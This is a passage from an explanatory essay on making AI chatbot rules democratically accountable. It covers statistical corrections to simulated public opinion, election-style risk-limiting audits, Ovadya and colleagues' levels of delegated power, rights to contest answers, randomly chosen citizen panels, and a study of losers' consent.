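Those experiments used GPT-4o mini and three small open models, so newer models may do better. But Hullman and colleagues expect a limit to this improvement, because people sometimes answer the same question differently on different days, and their view on one issue may not predict their view on another. They also ask whether researchers still need the simulation once they have enough human answers to estimate its error reliably.

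The company probably doesn't need simulations for quick judgments. If each case takes five minutes and reviewers earn £15 an hour, 200 human judgments cost £250, and another 200 would improve the estimate more than most simulations have. The correction makes more sense when people deliberate, because their judgments are then expensive. A citizens' jury that meets for four days might get through only a few dozen cases.

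It also matters how people reach the judgments used for the correction. If 200 people each judge a conversation alone on a screen, the corrected 57% is a better opinion poll. It can estimate what people would think after hearing one another only if the people judging have heard one another. The company would also need judgments from several panels, because a different panel might have been stricter, and the standard error from a single panel would not include that difference.

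The method also has conditions that a company could easily break. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) explains that the cases with human answers must come from the same population as the rest, and that nobody may train the model on the answers used to correct it, a mistake the paper calls double-dipping. If the company trained its simulation on the 200 judgments, the simulation would look accurate on those cases, and the company would be too confident about the others.

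The first condition also means that the company cannot correct the top score among 1,000 draft rules by subtracting the simulation's average error on ordinary drafts. The error is probably larger than average for the top-scoring draft, so people have to judge that draft itself.

The people who answer must also be typical of those who don't. If people who distrust AI companies refuse to take part, Song and colleagues' analysis implies that the corrected estimate will be wrong, and so will an estimate based on the human answers alone.

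A correction for the whole public can make the estimate for one group worse. Krsteski and colleagues applied one overall correction to a diet survey and checked seven groups. The error shrank for six groups but grew from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. A small group such as blind users would need a separate sample, as in an audit.

### Escalating to a full count

A corrected estimate does not oblige the company to act if the result is doubtful. Some election officials accept such an obligation in advance by using a risk-limiting audit. They keep the paper ballots that voters could check when they voted. After the machines report a winner, the officials draw ballots at random and read them by hand until they have strong evidence that the winner is correct. If the evidence remains weak, they keep drawing and may eventually count every ballot.

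In one version for two candidates, the officials keep a running score that starts at 1. If the machines reported that the winner got 60%, each sampled ballot for that candidate multiplies the score by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. Each ballot for the other candidate multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The officials can stop once the score reaches 20. If the reported winner did not really win, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, so the risk limit is 5%.

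If the winner really got 60% of the vote, the officials will need to check about 150 ballots on average. If the reported and actual shares are both 51%, they will need to check about 15,000. The audit therefore takes much more work when the result is close, which is when a mistake would be easiest to make.

An AI company could adopt the same procedure. If its simulated public supported a rule by 60 to 40, the company would ask randomly chosen people whether they supported it until the score reached 20. If the score had not reached 20 after 1,000 people, the company would have to convene a citizens' assembly. If real support were only 52%, the score would tend to fall, and the company would usually have to convene the assembly even though a narrow majority supported the rule. It seems reasonable to err toward holding an assembly.

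In this scheme, people's recorded judgments correspond to the ballots and the assembly to the full count. If the dispute is about the chatbot's answers rather than a rule, the full count would be a human review of every answer of the disputed kind. The procedure addresses a weakness of ordinary audits, which let a company see a bad result before deciding whether it matters.

The comparison fails because deliberation can change people's answers, while a recount only establishes how they already voted. An assembly might hear from blind users and reject a rule that 60% of the people polled had accepted. But the audit would have confirmed the 60%, so the assembly would never have met. The procedure protects against a simulation that misreports public opinion, but not against an opinion that people would abandon after hearing an objection. To find such opinions, the company would also have to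 send a random sample of the confirmed rules to an assembly.

Election audits also depend on somebody storing the ballots safely. If the storage fails, the audit cannot recover the right result. An AI company usually stores the conversations and judgments itself. It would need to hand them to an outside body before anyone knew which ones the auditors would select.

Hardly any arrangements for tying the scores to real deliberation exist yet. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, writes that there is no established certification standard for AI tools used in public deliberation, although international monitoring norms exist for election technology. Public bodies often lack the staff to audit the software they buy, so they waive their right to audit it or use that right badly. Weinberg wants standards and trained auditors. A vendor might tune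 its software to the certification test too, so the testers would need to keep changing the test cases.

### Democracy levels

Neither kind of statistical check determines who writes the rule. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes six levels for describing how much power a company or government has handed to a public process.

| Level | Role of the public process | Example for the rule on political views |
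|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Company staff write the rule |
| 1 | Informs the decision | An assembly gives advice and staff interpret it |
| 2 | Specifies the decision | The assembly writes the rule, which takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it in a way it fixed beforehand |
| 3 | Binds the company | The company has to adopt the rule if it is feasible |
| 4 | Starts automatically | A binding assembly meets before every major new model |
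| 5 | Governs itself | Public bodies also decide when and how assemblies meet |

By this standard, AI companies' experiments have given the public very little power. Ovadya and colleagues think Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI arguably moved from level 0 to level 1. Anthropic later used one of the resulting principles to train a model it released. The experiment could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had decided in advance how to edit, accept and reject the public's principles. Meta's Community Forums on AI are also at level 1.

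Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post, is at level 4 for individual posts because its rulings are regular and binding. It is only at level 1 when it advises on general policy. The Board was not designed to represent the public, so a high level doesn't guarantee a democratic process. Ovadya and colleagues therefore judge the quality of a process separately, asking, for instance, whether its participants are representative and well informed and whether the company can bind itself. They warn that moving up the levels with a poor process can commit a company to a bad decision.

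The levels are useful because satisfaction and fairness scores do not measure who has power. Ninety percent of participants could be satisfied with a process that is still at level 1. But a company could boast about reaching level 4 for its chatbot's tone of voice while staying at level 0 for the chatbot's political opinions. Ovadya and colleagues rate each area of decision separately, which makes this gap harder to hide as long as nobody averages the ratings.

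They don't want every decision at a high level. They think a company has most reason to give up power when a decision affects third parties, when people cannot easily avoid its effects, and when those effects are serious enough to justify the cost. If political commentary only annoyed people, the company could give each user an off switch. That would help the blind user, but it would not deal with the chatbot's influence on an election whose result everybody has to live with.

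### A right to contest

Audits and assemblies do little for the blind user until somebody brings up her problem. A right to contest an answer would guarantee that she could take it to a person with the power to change it. Leike's contest button would first start a simulated deliberation, after which a person might look at the case. A right to contest would also uncover faults too rare for a random sample to catch.

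Suppose a company gives a billion answers a day and users contest one in every 100,000. If three people each spend 15 minutes on a case and are paid £15 an hour, reviewing the 10,000 daily cases would cost about £110,000 a day, or £41 million a year. A large AI company could afford this, and it could reduce the cost by hearing similar complaints together and correcting the rule behind them. A small company would probably need to share a review body with others.

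The closest existing example that Ovadya and colleagues discuss is the Oversight Board's power over individual posts, which shows that a technology company can accept binding outside decisions on particular cases. A chatbot's private answers would be harder to review than public posts, because the user would have to agree to let strangers read the conversation.

A company could easily use this right to reassure the public by announcing how few answers users contest. That number would also fall if the company hid the button in a menu, and blind users couldn't complain at all if their screen readers couldn't find it. Outsiders could check for these problems by submitting complaints, including some through a screen reader, and seeing whether a person replied.

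### Panels the developer does not choose

People complain only about what they notice, and most users would never notice that a chatbot always puts one side's argument last. A panel chosen by lot could examine such patterns for them. If a new panel meets each time, the developer cannot have trained its simulation on the members' earlier answers. Frazier and Reddie's sealed cases have a similar purpose, but even with them, the developer could learn to imitate a panel that stayed the same for years.

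The OECD puts the average cost of a citizens' jury or panel at about €67,000, so four new ones a year would cost about €270,000. Governments already commission them regularly. According to Ovadya and colleagues, an outside organisation often runs the process, much as a specialist firm supplies an election system. At level 1, by contrast, a company consults the public when it likes and chooses the question itself.

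Hiring an outside organiser does not make a panel fully independent, since an organiser who hopes for another contract has a reason not to embarrass the company. It would be safer for several companies to pay into a common fund and let a public body choose the organisers.

A panel can also satisfy the usual statistics without being adequate. Its members might match the census in age, sex and region but include nobody who uses a screen reader. Agreement between successive panels would be reassuring if each had heard different witnesses. But if companies advertised that agreement, organisers would have a reason to produce it by giving every panel the same briefing.

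### Control of the agenda

Even an independent panel can be given the wrong question. The company might ask it whether political commentary should come before or after the answer, when the blind user would like none. Ovadya and colleagues call the question put to a process its remit, and a company can keep control of the remit even at high levels of the scale. At level 4, the process starts without the company's permission, but only within an area the company chose in advance. The public gains control over when and how such processes happen only at level 5.

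None of the AI companies' exercises that Ovadya and colleagues rate comes close to this. The best precedent is the permanent citizens' body in German-speaking Belgium. An AI company could copy it on a small scale by letting a standing group of citizens choose one question a year from users' suggestions.

The company would lose some control by opening the agenda, and the citizens would have to read many trivial or hostile suggestions. Organised campaigns would also have an advantage over scattered individuals if the group just took the most popular suggestion. The group could reduce this advantage by drawing part of its shortlist at random. The company shouldn't get credit for the number of suggestions it has "considered", because it could consider hundreds of harmless ones and still avoid the question about commentary.

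### A duty to adopt or answer

Weinberg notes a recurrent criticism of public participation, that citizens deliberate and make recommendations but then get an opaque official response or none at all. A duty to respond would address this. At level 2, a recommendation takes effect unless the company rejects it by a procedure, or for kinds of reasons, that it committed to beforehand. OpenAI, by contrast, gave its reasons for accepting or rejecting proposals only after it had seen the proposals.

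A binding decision is a stronger protection, but it does more harm if it turns out badly. Ovadya and colleagues would exempt a company from decisions that are technically or legally impossible to carry out, and they suggest that a decision could bind it for a limited time, such as two years. A time limit seems sensible for a rule about political commentary, because a later panel could correct a mistake. If a rule might expose people to serious danger, the company would have a good case for keeping a veto, as long as it had to defend its use in public.

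Some governments already act on a panel's recommendations, as Ireland's did on abortion and South Korea's did on the Shin-Kori reactors. AI companies that run level 1 exercises have no duty to act on the recommendations.

The share of recommendations that a company adopts would be a poor measure of its good faith, because the company could raise that share by asking only questions whose answers it already liked. It could also reply to every recommendation with the same polite paragraph. Weinberg suggests that organisers and independent auditors use AI to trace what became of each recommendation. They could also test a chatbot's behaviour before and after the company claimed to have adopted a rule.

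### Losers' consent

A public answer matters most to the people whose side lost. Political scientists call their willingness to accept the decision as legitimate "losers' consent." In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI system could strengthen losers' consent. Fulay also led the earlier comparison of delegates and trustees.

The researchers asked 181 Americans about three proposals, such as a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. About half first talked to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half saw a map of other participants, arranged by how strongly a language model predicted they would support the proposal. They could click on a person to read and hear parts of their interview. At the end, everybody learned that the decision had gone against them.

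Among people who had not done the interview, seeing the map raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and the feeling of understanding the decision by 0.77. It also made people more willing to abide by the decision, but that effect was smaller and less certain (0.34, p = 0.06). The interview made people feel more heard, but it reduced the map's effect on trust to about 0.18. The researchers suggest that people who had put more into the process may have been more resentful when they lost.

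The increase in trust is encouraging, since few things make losing easier to accept. But the decisions were not real, and the researchers chose the people on each map so that the predicted majority opposed the viewer. Supporters of the $30 minimum wage saw a crowd mostly against it, and opponents saw one mostly in favour. This was a sensible way to study how people react to losing, but it means participants' trust rose without a real majority behind the result.

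In a follow-up interview, one participant recalled suspecting that the percentages were not real. Hearing a recording of their own voice had reassured them that the profiles were genuine, which they were, but the suspicion about the percentages was justified. Losers' consent is therefore another form of perceived legitimacy, and a company could raise it with a well-designed display.

The participants asked for things that would be harder to fake. They wanted to see who had voted and how, and to read reasons for the decision. One objected that majority support was not a reason, because it left out whether the policy would be good for business. Others wanted to vote again after hearing the interviews, or to revise the proposal. A participant who felt bound to respect the result still expected some recourse: "Can I protest it? Can I write letters? Yes."

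These requests match the rights to contest a decision, reopen it and receive an answer. They also suggest that publishing the same set of votes for everybody would be a simple protection against an arranged majority. Two participants on opposite sides of the minimum wage question could have discovered the arrangement by comparing their screens.
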